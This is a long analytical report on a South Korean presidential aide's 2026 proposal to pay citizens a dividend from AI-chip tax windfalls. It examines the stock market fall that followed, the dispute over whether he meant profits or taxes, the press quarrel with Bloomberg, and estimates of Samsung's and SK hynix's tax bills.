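| | At 9:55 a.m. | At the close | Fall after 9:55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | +2.71% | −2.39% | 5.0% |
| Hyundai Motor | +5.26% | about 0% | 5.0% |
| Securities firms | −1.70% | −6.25% | 4.6% |
| Kospi | +1.28% | −2.29% | 3.5% |
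| Construction | −1.99% | −5.00% | 3.1% |
| Samsung Electronics | +0.18% | −2.28% | 2.5% |
| Telecommunications | +5.20% | +3.64% | 1.5% |

The pattern of losses fits profit-taking better than fear of a tax on chip profits. That fear should have pushed both chip companies down much further than the rest of the market. SK hynix did fall further than the index, but Samsung fell less, and the carmaker Hyundai Motor lost as much as SK hynix. Profit-taking would explain losses in both chips and cars, the two industries that had risen most in May. The table does not rule out a broader fear that the government was turning against business, which would also have hit carmakers and securities firms.

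### What an event study would show

Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of a piece of news from everything else that moves share prices. The first step is to choose a time window around the news. The second is to estimate the return that the shares would have earned in that window without it. For South Korean chip shares, a researcher could look at how they normally move with foreign chip shares:

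expected return = α + β × foreign return

α is the South Korean shares' average daily return when the foreign shares do not move, and β measures how strongly the South Korean shares respond when they do. The researcher estimates both from ordinary days before the event. If α is zero, β is 1.5 and foreign chip shares rise 2%, the expected return is 3%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, so if the South Korean shares rose only 1% that day, it would be −2 percentage points. Finally, the researcher compares this with the abnormal returns on ordinary days, because a gap of 2 points means little if gaps of that size are common.

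Taiwan and Japan are useful comparisons for 12 May because their markets were open at nearly the same hours as Seoul's. Taiwan's main index, the Taiex, rose 0.26%, and the chipmaker TSMC, which makes up over 40% of Taiwan's market value, rose 0.89%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end up but fall short of 42,000 points*. In Tokyo, the Nikkei 225 rose 0.52% and the broader Topix 0.83%, according to Arihant Capital's *Japanese stocks rise as AI optimism boosts technology shares* (2026).

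A rough version of the calculation sets α at zero and β at one, so that the expected return is simply the foreign return.

| Comparison | Foreign return | South Korean return | Abnormal return (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kospi and Taiex | +0.26% | −2.29% | −2.55 |
| Kospi and Nikkei 225 | +0.52% | −2.29% | −2.81 |
| Kospi and Topix | +0.83% | −2.29% | −3.12 |
| Samsung and TSMC | +0.89% | −2.28% | −3.17 |
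| SK hynix and TSMC | +0.89% | −2.39% | −3.28 |

The choice of β hardly matters because the foreign markets barely moved. With a β of 1.5, the abnormal return against the Taiex would be −2.68 points instead of −2.55.

US chip shares are harder to use because New York trades while Seoul is closed. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, rose 2.59% on Monday night, and the Kospi's higher opening on Tuesday reflected some of that. Oninvest's *High inflation interrupted chipmakers' rally* reports that the index fell 3% on Tuesday night, after official figures put US inflation at 3.8%. Seoul had closed hours before the figures were released, so only nervousness about them could have affected the Kospi on 12 May.

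Iran and US inflation therefore look like weak explanations for a fall that happened only in South Korea. Investors in Tokyo largely ignored Trump's comments on Iran that day, according to Arihant Capital. At their lowest on Tuesday, the Taiex was down 0.8% and the Kospi was down 5.1%. Both fell on Wednesday, when Asian markets could react to the US figures. The Kospi was down 2.02% at 9:07 a.m., according to The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Falls Early in the Session... Drops 2% to the 7,400 Level* (2026). The Taiex fell as much as 2.1% before closing down 1.25%, based on the figures in Chang (2026), *Taiwan Stock Market Falls 523 Points, Closes at 41374 Points*.

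Something in South Korea probably caused most of the fall. Kim's post and profit-taking after the May rally may both have contributed, but the daily figures cannot separate their effects. Nor do the figures show that Tuesday was unusual for the Kospi. The index had risen by an average of about 3.5% a day over the previous five trading days, so an abnormal return of about −3 points was close to an ordinary day's movement, though it would have been remarkable in a quiet market.

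Trading over the following days makes profit-taking more plausible. On Friday 15 May the Kospi passed 8,000 for the first time, reached 8,046.78 and then fell back to the 7,400s, while foreigners sold 6.28 trillion won of shares, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Is It the “8,000-Point Curse”?* (2026). It closed 6.9% below its high that day, compared with 4.5% below on 12 May. On Monday 18 May the index fell by more than 5% in the first 20 minutes and then closed slightly up, Financial News reported. By then the presidential office had disowned the dividend and Kim had said that the proposal involved no new tax. Some investors may still have worried about it, but swings this large could clearly happen without a new post from Kim.

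A researcher could learn more from a narrower window, using minute-by-minute prices and the exact times of the first English headline, the CNN report and Kim's clarification to see which came just before the turn. If the headline appeared at 9:58, the case against the post would be much weaker. If it appeared at 10:30, the post could have deepened the fall but not started it. On the present evidence, the post probably worsened a fall that the rally had made likely anyway, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

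### What investors feared

The most direct fear was a new levy on chip companies. KB Securities put the Kospi's price at 7.77 times the profits that analysts expected for the next 12 months. At that ratio, a 2.7% fall in share prices is equivalent to losing about 21% of one year's profit, or 2.7% of the profit in every future year. A 27% chance of a permanent levy that took a tenth of all profits would produce the same fall. Such worries are not absurd, so a tax scare could explain a fall of this size.

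Samsung and SK hynix fell by about as much as the index, which the prospect of a levy on chips alone would not explain. The two companies make up about half of the market's value, so they would have had to fall by about 5.4% to lower the index by 2.7% on their own.

Investors also worried that a government that claimed a share of unusually high profits once could do so again, perhaps in another industry. Chaewon Lee, chairman of Life Asset Management in Seoul, told the Financial Times that Kim's words were controversial because he had at first seemed to propose redistributing both excess profits and additional tax revenue. Lee said investors needed clearer signals about how the scheme would work. The government had surprised investors on tax before. In 2025 it proposed higher taxes on investors and companies when the Kospi had risen more than 30% that year, and Citigroup downgraded emerging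 Asian shares in response, according to Daum's *Tax reform plan triggers dilemma between market momentum and fiscal expansion*.

Shareholders also had reason to worry about the "Korea discount", the tendency of South Korean shares to sell for less than similar shares elsewhere. Investors usually attribute it to weak protection for minority shareholders and to the power of the families that control the large conglomerates. Over the past 15 years the Kospi has traded at around one times book value, which is companies' assets minus their debts as recorded in their accounts, according to Societe Generale's *Plunge in South Korean stocks saps an astounding market ride for now*. President Lee had promised to improve governance and raise share prices, and on 12 May the ratio stood at 2.34. Much of the increase reflected chip profits, but some presumably reflected trust in the reforms. Namuh Rhee,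 chairman of the Korean Corporate Governance Forum, said that investors took Kim's comments as a hint of anti-market policies and feared that the government might retreat from the reforms. This fear would affect shares in every industry, so it fits the broad fall better than fear of a levy on chips does.

### The market on later dates

The Kospi fell again when the government returned to the subject of a dividend. On 8 June, President Lee promised a plan for the excess tax revenue, and the index fell 8.29% to 7,484.41, a much larger fall than the one on 12 May. Someone who knew only the date and the promise might have blamed Lee, but Jun (2026), in *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*, attributed the fall to a worldwide drop in chip shares.

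Lee again discussed sharing AI's gains in an interview on 10 June. Share prices may have dipped that day, but by 19 June the Kospi had reached a peak of 9,385, up 25% from its close on 8 June.

On 24 June, some analysts linked a sudden drop in share prices to Kim's remarks to the Kwanhun Club that day, according to a one-line note on the Chinese financial website JRJ. The note is weak evidence because it doesn't name the analysts or give the size of the fall.

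The announcement of the Future Fund on 21 August is also a limited test, even though the government was presenting an official plan this time. *From euphoria to despair, Korea reckons with stock mania's emotional toll* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the Kospi had by then already fallen 30% from its June peak, so a small reaction to the fund would be very hard to detect. Investors may also have expected the announcement, since Lee had promised a plan in June, in which case prices would have adjusted before August.

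The largest falls came in the autumn, and South Korean tax policy was not their main cause. On 15 October the Kospi dropped 7.57% to 5,554.22 because of high US inflation, rising interest rates on US government debt and doubts about AI spending, according to *Black Thursday* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026). *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) reports that the index closed at 4,708.54 on 23 November as investors around the world sold AI-related shares. That close was half the June peak and 37% below the lowest point of 12 May.

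## The dispute over whether Kim meant profits or taxes

Before the market closed on 12 May, Kim told several news organisations that he wanted to use the excess tax revenue that the AI boom would bring in and was not proposing a new windfall tax. By the next day, Kim's side was describing the source of the money more broadly, as additional tax revenue "and other fiscal capacity" (Sung 2026, *President Lee Calls Reports on Kim Yong-beom’s Remarks About Corporate Excess Profits*). Fiscal capacity can include a government's room to borrow, so this version ties the dividend less strictly to a tax surplus than the post did, though neither version would raise any company's tax bill.

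The presidential office also responded on 12 May, calling the post a personal opinion "unrelated to any internal discussion or review", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal*. Kim had explained what the idea was, but investors also needed to know whose idea it was, because a new tax on chip companies would worry them far more as a government plan than as one aide's suggestion.

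Jung Chung-rae, who then led the Democratic Party, backed the office's account on 13 May. He said Kim had not discussed the proposal with the party before posting it, and compared the post to opening a rice cooker before the rice is done, Asianet Newsable reported. Jung wanted academics to study the idea and the public to debate it first. If the leader of the majority party had not heard of the plan, a bill was probably not close, but the president's staff could have discussed it among themselves without telling the party.

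### Lee's X post and the word "review"

On 13 May, Lee shared a news report on X about criticism from Park Su-young, the People Power Party lawmaker, who had called Kim's idea a "corporate profit distribution system". Lee wrote that some media had edited Kim's words to turn a dividend from excess tax revenue into one from company profits, and called this "malicious fake news". The complaint seems partly misdirected, because a newspaper that accurately reports a lawmaker's criticism has not edited Kim's words. Still, anyone writing about that criticism on 13 May should have included Kim's explanation from the day before.

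Lee also restated what Kim had said, and English translations of his sentence differ. In The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), Lee describes Kim as having said that the government was already reviewing a plan to distribute the excess tax revenue, which would contradict the presidential office's statement of the previous day. Asianet Newsable, which relied on the Korea Herald, and Sung translated the sentence without naming anyone who was carrying out a review. Korean often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator may have to supply one. The Asia Business Daily used a different wording eight days later, in *President Lee Praises Bloomberg's Correction on 'National Dividend'*.

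| Translation of Lee's sentence | Key words | Who is reviewing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The Asia Business Daily, 13 May | "the government is reviewing a plan" | The government |
| Asianet Newsable | "Reviewing a plan to distribute" | Not stated |
| Sung | "a review of a plan to distribute" | Not stated |
| The Asia Business Daily, 21 May | "a proposal to consider distributing" | Nobody yet |

The rest of Lee's post supports the versions that leave out the government. Lee contrasted his sentence with the false report, in which Kim "advocated for reviewing" a dividend from company profits. The two differ on where the money would come from, but in both Kim seems to be asking for a review. If so, Lee was not announcing a review, and the two official accounts do not directly contradict each other.

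The presidential office had distanced itself from Kim's post, yet a day later President Lee defended its content. If Lee thought Kim had spoken out of turn, he could have just repeated that the idea was Kim's own. The Korea Economic Daily wrote, in an article carried by Bloomingbit, that Lee's intervention had pushed the matter into a broader policy debate.

On 14 May the office denied another report, that it had ordered a review of how to use the extra tax revenue from chips. An official called the report "not true" but added that the government was continuously discussing tax revenue and the direction of public investment, according to Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae Says Report on Using Semiconductor Windfall Tax Revenue* (2026). Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae denies any ongoing review on 'public dividends'* reports a narrower denial, covering only a review of payments to the public. The narrower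 denial is easy to believe, but whether the broader one is true depends on what counts as a review, since the discussions the official described would make up much of one.

### The letter to Bloomberg and the correction

According to The Asia Business Daily, the presidential office objected mainly to two things in its letter to Bloomberg, also dated 14 May. It objected that Bloomberg had presented Kim's remarks as a call to redistribute company profits or impose a windfall tax. It also objected that Bloomberg's reports and editorials had wrongly portrayed him as late to clarify his position. The office demanded a correction and an official apology.

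Bloomberg had already revised the part of its story that drew the first objection before the letter arrived. The version that Bloomberg Tax published late on 12 May begins with a dividend paid from "taxes on AI profits" and includes Kim's explanation about excess tax revenue. That phrase could still mean either the corporate tax that companies already pay or a new tax on top of it.

The second objection is only partly fair. Kim had linked the dividend to tax before share prices fell, writing on 11 May that it would be a hollow idea without excess tax revenue. But his explicit statement that he was not proposing a windfall tax came only after the fall. Bloomberg could accurately report that Kim had clarified his position, but not that he had changed it.

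By 21 May Bloomberg had corrected its report to say that Kim proposed using excess tax revenue generated from AI profits. The corrected report also included the office's position that this was Kim's personal opinion and not government policy. Bloomberg does not appear to have apologised or withdrawn its account of how the post affected share prices. The correction did not settle whether Kim or Bloomberg had upset the market.

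The added statement that the proposal was Kim's personal opinion may have mattered more to investors than the change from profits to tax. Bloomberg Tax's headline attributed the proposal to "Korea," which made one aide's Facebook post sound like a government proposal.

In a post on X on 21 May, Lee welcomed the correction as an example of dignified and accurate journalism. He contrasted Bloomberg with South Korean outlets that, he said, fabricated stories for political reasons and refused to correct them. A week earlier, his office had accused Bloomberg of harming investors.

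### The opposition's charges and the quarrel over press freedom

The People Power Party had attacked the proposal itself before it took up the treatment of the press. On 12 May its floor leader, Song Eon-seok, criticized a "shocking anti-market mindset" that treated companies' excess profits as something for society to recover. The opposition also called for Kim's dismissal. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, asked whether taking and redistributing companies' earnings was not "something only a communist party would do", The Asia Business Daily reported. The Democratic Party lawmaker Ahn Do-geol called such attacks red-baiting.

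The charge of communism fails even if Kim did want a new tax. Communist governments took over companies, whereas Samsung and SK hynix would still have belonged to their shareholders under any reading of the post. Conservative governments in Seoul have also taxed corporate profits to fund public services, and Britain's Conservative government introduced a windfall tax on oil and gas producers in 2022. Song's complaint about an anti-market attitude is more serious, because companies may invest less if they expect the government to claim more of their profits whenever they do well.

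On 16 May the opposition criticised the letter. Jang wrote that the real victims were the public and the investors who had lost money, The Asia Business Daily reported. Park Choong-kwon, a spokesman for the party's election committee, said the government had silenced the media at home and was now demanding apologies from abroad. Jang also claimed that South Korean media deleted articles at Lee's slightest remark, and mentioned rumours that several television channels might close by the end of the year, according to Financial News' *PPP Slams Blue House Over Bloomberg News Complaint* (2026). Jang offered no evidence for the rumours.

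Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party spokeswoman, replied that correcting factual errors is "the government's obvious duty". She argued that asking for a correction with accurate evidence helps maintain trust in the state and reduce economic uncertainty.

The Democratic Party has the better case about Bloomberg. The office wrote a letter, as any person or company that disputes a story may do, and it had little power over a large foreign news organisation that could have refused. But demanding an apology goes further than correcting facts, and so does objecting to editorials, which are meant to express opinions.

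The government's treatment of South Korean media gives more cause for concern. Lee had warned earlier that spreading fake news about state affairs could be a serious crime. According to a Korea Herald account carried by Asianet Newsable, one of the disputed reports disappeared after Lee drew attention to it on X. The publisher may have decided that the report was wrong, but an editor has reason to delete even an accurate article when a president who has mentioned criminal penalties complains about it. This supports part of Jang's charge, although one deleted report does not establish a pattern.

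Park Choong-kwon also called the distinction between excess profits and excess tax revenue a "petty word game". The distinction matters to shareholders, because only a new tax would cost them money. His criticism is stronger against Kim's moral argument, which did not depend on how the state collected the money.

### How far the post invited the misreading

News organisations that had the same text on 12 May described it differently. Korea Herald's *Lee aide suggests sharing AI boom tax windfalls through ‘citizen dividend’* presented the proposal from the start as one about tax revenue. AsiaNews put "AI profit sharing" in its headline and "excess tax revenue" in its first sentence. One Financial News headline said Kim asked to "return part of the profits to all citizens", but the article said the money would come from tax. Another Financial News article that day called the dividend a return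 of companies' excess profits in one sentence and a redistribution of tax revenue in the next.

A careful reader could therefore have understood the post correctly on the first day. But so many journalists confused profits with taxes that carelessness or malice alone doesn't explain the confusion well. The post itself alternated between the two, and a headline that used its most memorable phrase would leave out the condition that made the proposal harmless to shareholders.

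Kim's post appeared while Samsung's union was demanding a larger share of the company's profits as bonuses. Readers who had been hearing about that demand for weeks would easily mistake the post for another claim on chip profits. Park Su-young described Kim's proposal as going one step further than the union.

Jang cited Kim's comparison to Norway as evidence of what Kim really wanted. Norway's oil revenue comes partly from state ownership and a special tax on oil companies, so the comparison could suggest that Kim had more than the ordinary corporate tax in mind. But Kim praised how Norway saved and used the money, and did not recommend its way of collecting it.

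Kim could have prevented most of the confusion with one sentence near the top of his post saying that the dividend would use only existing taxes and that no company would pay more. As a former vice minister of finance, he knew the subject well enough to foresee the problem. Critics who kept describing a plan to seize profits after Kim's explanation have less excuse than those who misread the post on the morning of 12 May.

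Other politicians close to the government also failed to distinguish between profits and taxes. On 14 May, the day of the letter to Bloomberg, the Democratic Party lawmaker Jin Sung-jun said on the radio that excess corporate profits could widen the wealth gap and that dealing with them was a major task. According to Financial News, Lee himself called on 10 June for returning part of the "excess profits" to the public, four weeks after he had attacked the media for attributing a similar idea to Kim. Lee may have been using the phrase loosely to mean the tax on those profits, in which case journalists who had used it loosely in May deserved the same allowance.

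Yoon and Jeon (2026) reported in *Conflicting messages on 'excess profits' sow public confusion* that ministers were inconsistent too, and that experts considered excess profit ill-defined. Herald Business' *Excess profit → excess tax revenue → excess profit* raises the possibility that the government kept changing its terms to start a debate. Jung's complaint that nobody had consulted the party makes a coordinated plan in May less likely, though an aide can test public opinion without telling the party first.

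### The local elections and public opinion

The post gave the People Power Party a campaign issue for the local elections on 3 June. Jang made the remark about communism at a campaign launch in North Gyeongsang, a conservative south-eastern province, and Park Choong-kwon criticised the Bloomberg letter on behalf of the party's election committee. The criticism could appeal to people who had lost money on 12 May and to those who already distrusted Lee's support for basic income.

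The Democratic Party mostly tried to put the subject off. On 12 May its floor spokeswoman said the party was not yet in a position to discuss the proposal. Two days later its chief spokesman, Kang Jun-hyun, said there would be time to discuss it after enough academic debate about AI and other advanced industries. This left the proposal open without requiring candidates for mayor or governor to defend it. Financial News reported that observers expected the government to return to the extra revenue after the vote. Lee did so five days after the vote. He may have waited for the election to pass, though his anniversary press conference was an obvious occasion anyway.

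Pollsters do not seem to have published any results specifically on a people's dividend, so there is no good evidence of how many voters supported it or whether it changed their vote. To get useful answers, pollsters would have to state where the money comes from, because people might welcome a payment from tax that companies already owe but reject one that needs a new tax. A question about "sharing AI profits" would not separate the two.

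## From chip profits to tax receipts

According to Kim, the people's dividend would come out of tax that was already due. The amount available depends on what the chip companies earn and how much is left after the tax and budget rules are applied.

### What Samsung and SK hynix earned

| Operating profit (trillion won) | Samsung Electronics | SK hynix | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 20.1 | about 19 | about 39 |
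| January–March 2026 | 57.2 | 37.6 | 94.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 89.5 | 60.5 | 150.0 |
| July–September 2026 | 107.4 | 83.3 | 190.7 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 254.1 | 181.5 | 435.6 |

The SK hynix figure for late 2025 is its profit for the whole year, 47.2 trillion won, minus its profit for the first three quarters. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung became the first South Korean company to make a quarterly profit of more than 100 trillion won, according to *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다* (권, 2026). Nvidia, which designs most of the processors that use this memory, had made about 85 trillion won in the quarter it reported in August.

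Chips accounted for 106.5 trillion won of Samsung's 107.4 trillion won profit, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Analysts estimated that its phones, televisions and appliances together lost about 2 trillion won, partly because those divisions also have to pay the new memory prices.

Those prices explain most of the boom. The average price of a standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip for personal computers rose from $13 in March to $26 in September, and that of a common type of NAND flash rose from $17.73 to $30.61. HBM, the stacked memory for AI processors, raises profits directly because it sells at a high price. It also makes ordinary memory scarcer because manufacturers have moved much of their advanced DRAM equipment to HBM, as 권 (2026) explains in *삼성 107조 이어 SK하이닉스도 '역대 최대'…3분기 영업익 77조 전망*.

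When prices rise this quickly, most of the extra revenue becomes profit. SK hynix's third-quarter sales were 104.6 trillion won, 32% more than in the second quarter, according to *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). Sales rose by about 25 trillion won while costs rose by less than 3 trillion, so about 90% of the extra sales became profit, and the operating margin reached 80%. A fall in prices would cut profit just as directly.

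### How profit becomes corporate tax

South Korea taxes company profits in brackets, from 10% on the first 200 million won to 25% on everything above 300 billion won. The lower brackets save Samsung and SK hynix less than 10 billion won each, so their rate is in effect 25% on all taxable profit. The top rate was 24% from 2023 to 2025. The 2025 tax reform restored the 25% rate for financial years beginning in 2026, according to KPMG's *2025 Tax Reform*. Asia News Network reported in *South Korea President Lee Jae Myung rolls back Yoon-era tax cuts* that the government expected the whole tax package to bring in an additional 8 trillion won. At the profits analysts now forecast for 2026, the extra percentage point could bring in up to 6.5 trillion won from Samsung and SK hynix.

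Credits for investment and research then reduce the bill. A credit is subtracted from the tax itself, not from the taxable profit. Suppose a company makes a taxable profit of 100 trillion won, spends 30 trillion on new plant and can claim 20% of that as a credit. It owes 25 trillion before the credit and 19 trillion after it. Since the start of 2026, multinational companies whose tax rate in South Korea falls below a 15% floor have had to pay a top-up, according to EY (2026). On 3 August the finance ministry proposed a new credit for goods produced in South Korea in six fields, including semiconductors, according to Samil PwC's *2026년 세제개편안* (2026). If it became law, the same profits would yield less tax in later years.

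Companies pay tax in two stages. Those whose financial year ends in December pay an interim amount for the first half by 31 August and settle the rest the following March. Most can base the August payment on half of the previous year's tax. But about 2,600 companies in large business groups must calculate it from their January to June accounts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *545,000 Corporations Subject to Interim Prepayment in August*. Samsung and SK hynix belong to such groups. If they could have used the previous year's figure, most of the tax on the boom would not have arrived until March 2027.

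| Profit earned in | Samsung and SK hynix together (trillion won) | When the tax on it mainly arrives |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 62.6 | March 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | 244.9 | August and September 2026 |
| July–December 2026 | about 406 (forecast) | March 2027 |
| January–June 2027 | not yet known | August and September 2027 |

The forecast in the third row follows from figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026), which reports that analysts expected full-year profits of 385 trillion won for Samsung and 266 trillion won for SK hynix.

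The delay explains why the boom was hard to see in the tax figures when Kim wrote the May post. From January to April, corporate tax receipts were only 3.2 trillion won higher than a year earlier. By the end of September, the increase had reached 52 trillion won (김, 2026, *9월까지 국세수입 385조…법인세만 52조 급증*). September alone brought in 36.2 trillion won of corporate tax, nearly three times as much as in September 2025. Part of this came from the August payment, which companies may pay in instalments (김, 2026, *반도체가 벌고, 세금이 거뒀다···9월 법인세 전년比 23조원 폭증*).

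### Estimating the chip companies' tax bill

The simplest estimate multiplies operating profit by the top tax rate of 25%. Combined operating profit is forecast at 651 trillion won for 2026, which would yield about 163 trillion won in tax. This is close to an upper limit because it leaves out all tax credits.

The companies' spring payments give a more realistic rate. The Investor reports that Samsung paid 3.99 trillion won of corporate tax in the first half of 2026 and SK hynix paid 7.22 trillion, for a total of 11.21 trillion. That is about 18% of what they earned in the second half of 2025. SK hynix's rate was about 24% and Samsung's about 12%. Samsung may have had larger credits, and its foreign subsidiaries pay tax abroad on some of its profit. The comparison is rough because the March payment settles the tax for the whole year, which corrects any error in the previous August's payment.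 At 18%, the companies would owe about 117 trillion won on their 2026 profits. At the 15% minimum, they would owe 98 trillion.

| Estimate | Operating profit assumed (trillion won) | Tax (trillion won) | Tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KB Securities, April | 500 | 124.9 | 25% |
| The Asia Business Daily column | about 500 | about 120 | 24% |
| Financial News, August | 500–600 | more than 100 | at least 17–20% |
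| Top rate, no credits | 651 | 163 | 25% |
| Rate paid in spring 2026 | 651 | 117 | 18% |
| Minimum rate | 651 | 98 | 15% |

The KB Securities estimate comes from Jae Gyun Lim, quoted in Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are keeping Korea afloat* (2026). It is almost exactly what the top tax rate would produce, so Lim seems to have assumed no tax credits. The figure of more than 100 trillion appears in Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to Pay 11 Trillion Won* (2026), which warns that credits and the timing of profits could change it. That article prints many other amounts at a tenth of their true size. The column, The Asia Business Daily's *Excess Tax Revenue Solutions*, forecasts that the 120 trillion will arrive in 2026. That is too early, because the companies will not pay tax on most of that year's profit until the following March.

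Operating profit is also an imperfect guide to taxable profit. SK hynix's third-quarter net income was 39.8 trillion won, less than half its operating profit. Tax at 25% would account for about 21 trillion won of the difference, so the company must have had more than 20 trillion won of other costs or losses. If these were mostly falls in the recorded value of investments it still holds, they would probably not reduce its tax yet.

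The government's forecast suggests that the lower tax rate, 18%, is closer to the truth than 25%. The government expects 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax from all companies in 2027. If Samsung and SK hynix earn as much in the first half of 2027 as in the second half of 2026, they will pay tax during 2027 on about 812 trillion won of profit. At 25%, they would pay 203 trillion, leaving only 14 trillion to come from all other companies. At 18%, they would pay 146 trillion, leaving 71 trillion, which is much more plausible because all companies together paid about 85 trillion in 2025. The forecast could also fit a higher rate if chip profits fall early in 2027, but 216.7 trillion is hard to reach unless the two companies keep earning very large profits until at least the middle of the year.

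### Tax on bonuses and share trading

Corporate tax accounts for just over half of the unexpected tax revenue. Chip workers also pay income tax on their bonuses, which rise with profit under the companies' union agreements. KB Securities estimated in April that 16 trillion won of bonuses at SK hynix would bring in about 6 trillion won of income tax, a rate of 37.5%. The government's net gain is smaller because bonuses reduce the company's taxable profit. If SK hynix had kept the 16 trillion, it would have owed up to 4 trillion more in corporate tax. That leaves a net gain of about 2 trillion, or less if shareholders would have paid tax on some of the money as dividends.

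Sellers pay the tax on share trading on the value of the sale, whether they made a profit or a loss. The rate rose to 0.20% in 2026, according to Regfollower, so someone who sells 10 million won of shares pays 20,000 won. Part of the levy on Kospi trades is a special rural development tax reserved for farming and fishing areas. Investors traded 1,449.4 trillion won of listed shares in March, about four times as much as a year earlier, which at 0.20% yields about 2.9 trillion won in tax. From January to April, receipts from the securities transaction tax alone rose by 290.9% to 4.1 trillion won, Financial News' *Semiconductor Boom Pushes Tax Revenue Above Forecast* (2026) reported. The higher rate explains part of the increase, as 서울신문's *9월 법인세 187.6% 급증… 1~9월 총 수입 385조* (2026) points out for September.

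Rising share prices also increase income tax receipts. Tax receipts in October were 47.1 trillion won, 6.0 trillion more than in October 2025, and the largest part of the increase was 2.7 trillion of income tax from capital gains on listed shares and from higher wages, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's Oct tax revenue grows in double digits on strong income* (2026). These taxes rose with the stock market, which was already falling in October. A sudden fall can briefly increase trading as frightened investors sell, but a long slump would reduce both trading and gains.

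### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

| Forecast of national tax revenue | Trillion won | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, first budget | 390.2 | |
| 2026, supplementary budget in the spring | 415.4 | +25.2 |
| 2026, new estimate of 30 September | 478.6 | +63.2 |
| 2027, budget proposal | 584.4 | +105.8 |

By September the government expected 88.4 trillion won more tax revenue for 2026 than in its first budget, an increase of 23%. Only the 63.2 trillion above the supplementary budget counted as excess tax revenue. The 15.2% forecasting error against that budget was the fifth largest on record and the largest since 2000, according to *정부, 올해 63조 초과세수 전망…반도체 호황 영향* (최, 2026). Corporate tax contributed 35.0 trillion won of the excess, income tax 15.6 trillion and value-added tax 2.4 trillion. Most of the remaining 10 trillion or so probably came from share trading.

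Kim had complained in May that official forecasters could not keep up with the chip boom, and the September estimate proved Kim right. The finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, told lawmakers on 6 October that the AI model the ministry used for its spring forecast had missed the boom, according to 임 (2026), in *내년 세수 37%가 법인세…의존도 높아 세수 전망도 '출렁'*. The model estimates companies' operating profits before their accounts are available. Other forecasters also underestimated the boom. Financial firms' profit forecasts for the two chip companies rose from 339 trillion won in February to 638 trillion in September. As late as June, Financial News projected from the receipts so far that the year's tax revenue would be between 425 and 432 trillion won, about 50 trillion too low.

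The September forecast looks sound. The government had collected 385 trillion won by the end of that month and about 432 trillion by the end of October. To meet the forecast, it needs another 46.5 trillion in November and December, compared with about 43 trillion in the same two months of 2025.

The 2027 forecast carries more risk because it depends heavily on one tax. Corporate tax made up 18.6% of national tax revenue in 2024 and 22.6% in 2025. The government expects it to make up 28.5% in 2026 and 37.1% in 2027, when it should exceed income tax for the first time since 2012, according to 김 (2026), in *'삼전닉스' 잘나가니 법인세도 '껑충'···내년 216조원, 소득세 추월*. A large share of the corporate tax will come from two companies that sell much the same product, while income tax comes from millions of wages that change slowly.

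### How much the government was free to use

Under the rules in force during 2026, before parliament changed the grant system and created the Future Fund, the national government had to pass on 40.03% of most domestic taxes, with 19.24% going to local governments and 20.79% to regional education offices. Because these shares were fixed, any rise in tax revenue from a chip boom automatically raised school budgets, even though the number of pupils was falling.

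The law then requires minimum shares of any year-end surplus to go to the bailout fund and debt repayment. The table traces 100 won of chip profit through both sets of rules, assuming the company pays 18% in tax and the whole amount becomes surplus.

| Step | Amount taken (won) | Amount left (won) |
|---|---|---|
| Company earns operating profit | | 100.0 |
| Company and shareholders keep 82% | 82.0 | 18.0 |
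| Local governments receive 19.24% of the tax | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Education offices receive 20.79% of the tax | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Bailout fund receives 30% of the remainder | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Debt repayment receives 30% of what is left | 2.3 | 5.3 |

About 5 won of the original 100 is available for a new purpose such as a dividend, or a little over 7 won if the tax rate is 25%.

Of the 63.2 trillion won of excess tax revenue, 최 counts 56.2 trillion as available to the planned fund. The difference presumably consists of taxes earmarked for specific uses, such as the rural development tax. Under the old rules, 33.7 trillion of the 56.2 trillion would remain after the grants, and about 16.5 trillion after the payments for the bailout fund and the debt. Shared equally among roughly 51 million people, that would be a one-time payment of about 320,000 won each, or around $240 at early December exchange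 rates.

A supplementary budget could have made more money available, because money that parliament spends during the year never becomes a surplus. Local governments and schools would still have been entitled to their share. The government would also have needed one of the legal grounds for a supplementary budget, such as a recession, which is difficult to claim in a boom.

The government also had no spare cash in the ordinary sense, since it ran a deficit of 32 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026. This was 70 trillion less than a year earlier and the lowest for the period in eight years, according to 서울신문's *세수 호조에 나라살림 적자 32조원…1년 새 70조원 줄어* (2026). Central government debt still grew by more than 100 trillion won between the end of 2025 and September. Any dividend in 2026 would therefore have meant more borrowing. This makes Kim's comparison with Norway less apt, because Norway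 was saving money that it did not need to borrow. It is not a decisive objection to a dividend, since governments with deficits routinely pay for pensions and schools.

### What happened after 2021 and 2022

The chip boom that Kim cited as a wasted chance brought in 61.4 trillion won more tax than originally budgeted in 2021 and 52.5 trillion more in 2022. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who took office in May 2022, used that year's extra revenue for a record supplementary budget of 62 trillion won, which went largely on payments such as compensation to small businesses for pandemic losses. The Asia Business Daily's column argues that his government spent the money without clear principles while the deficit was above 90 trillion won. The small businesses' losses were real, and many came from state-ordered closures, so it is too harsh to call the spending a waste, though it left nothing for later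 years.

| Year | Tax revenue compared with the original budget (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | +61.4 |
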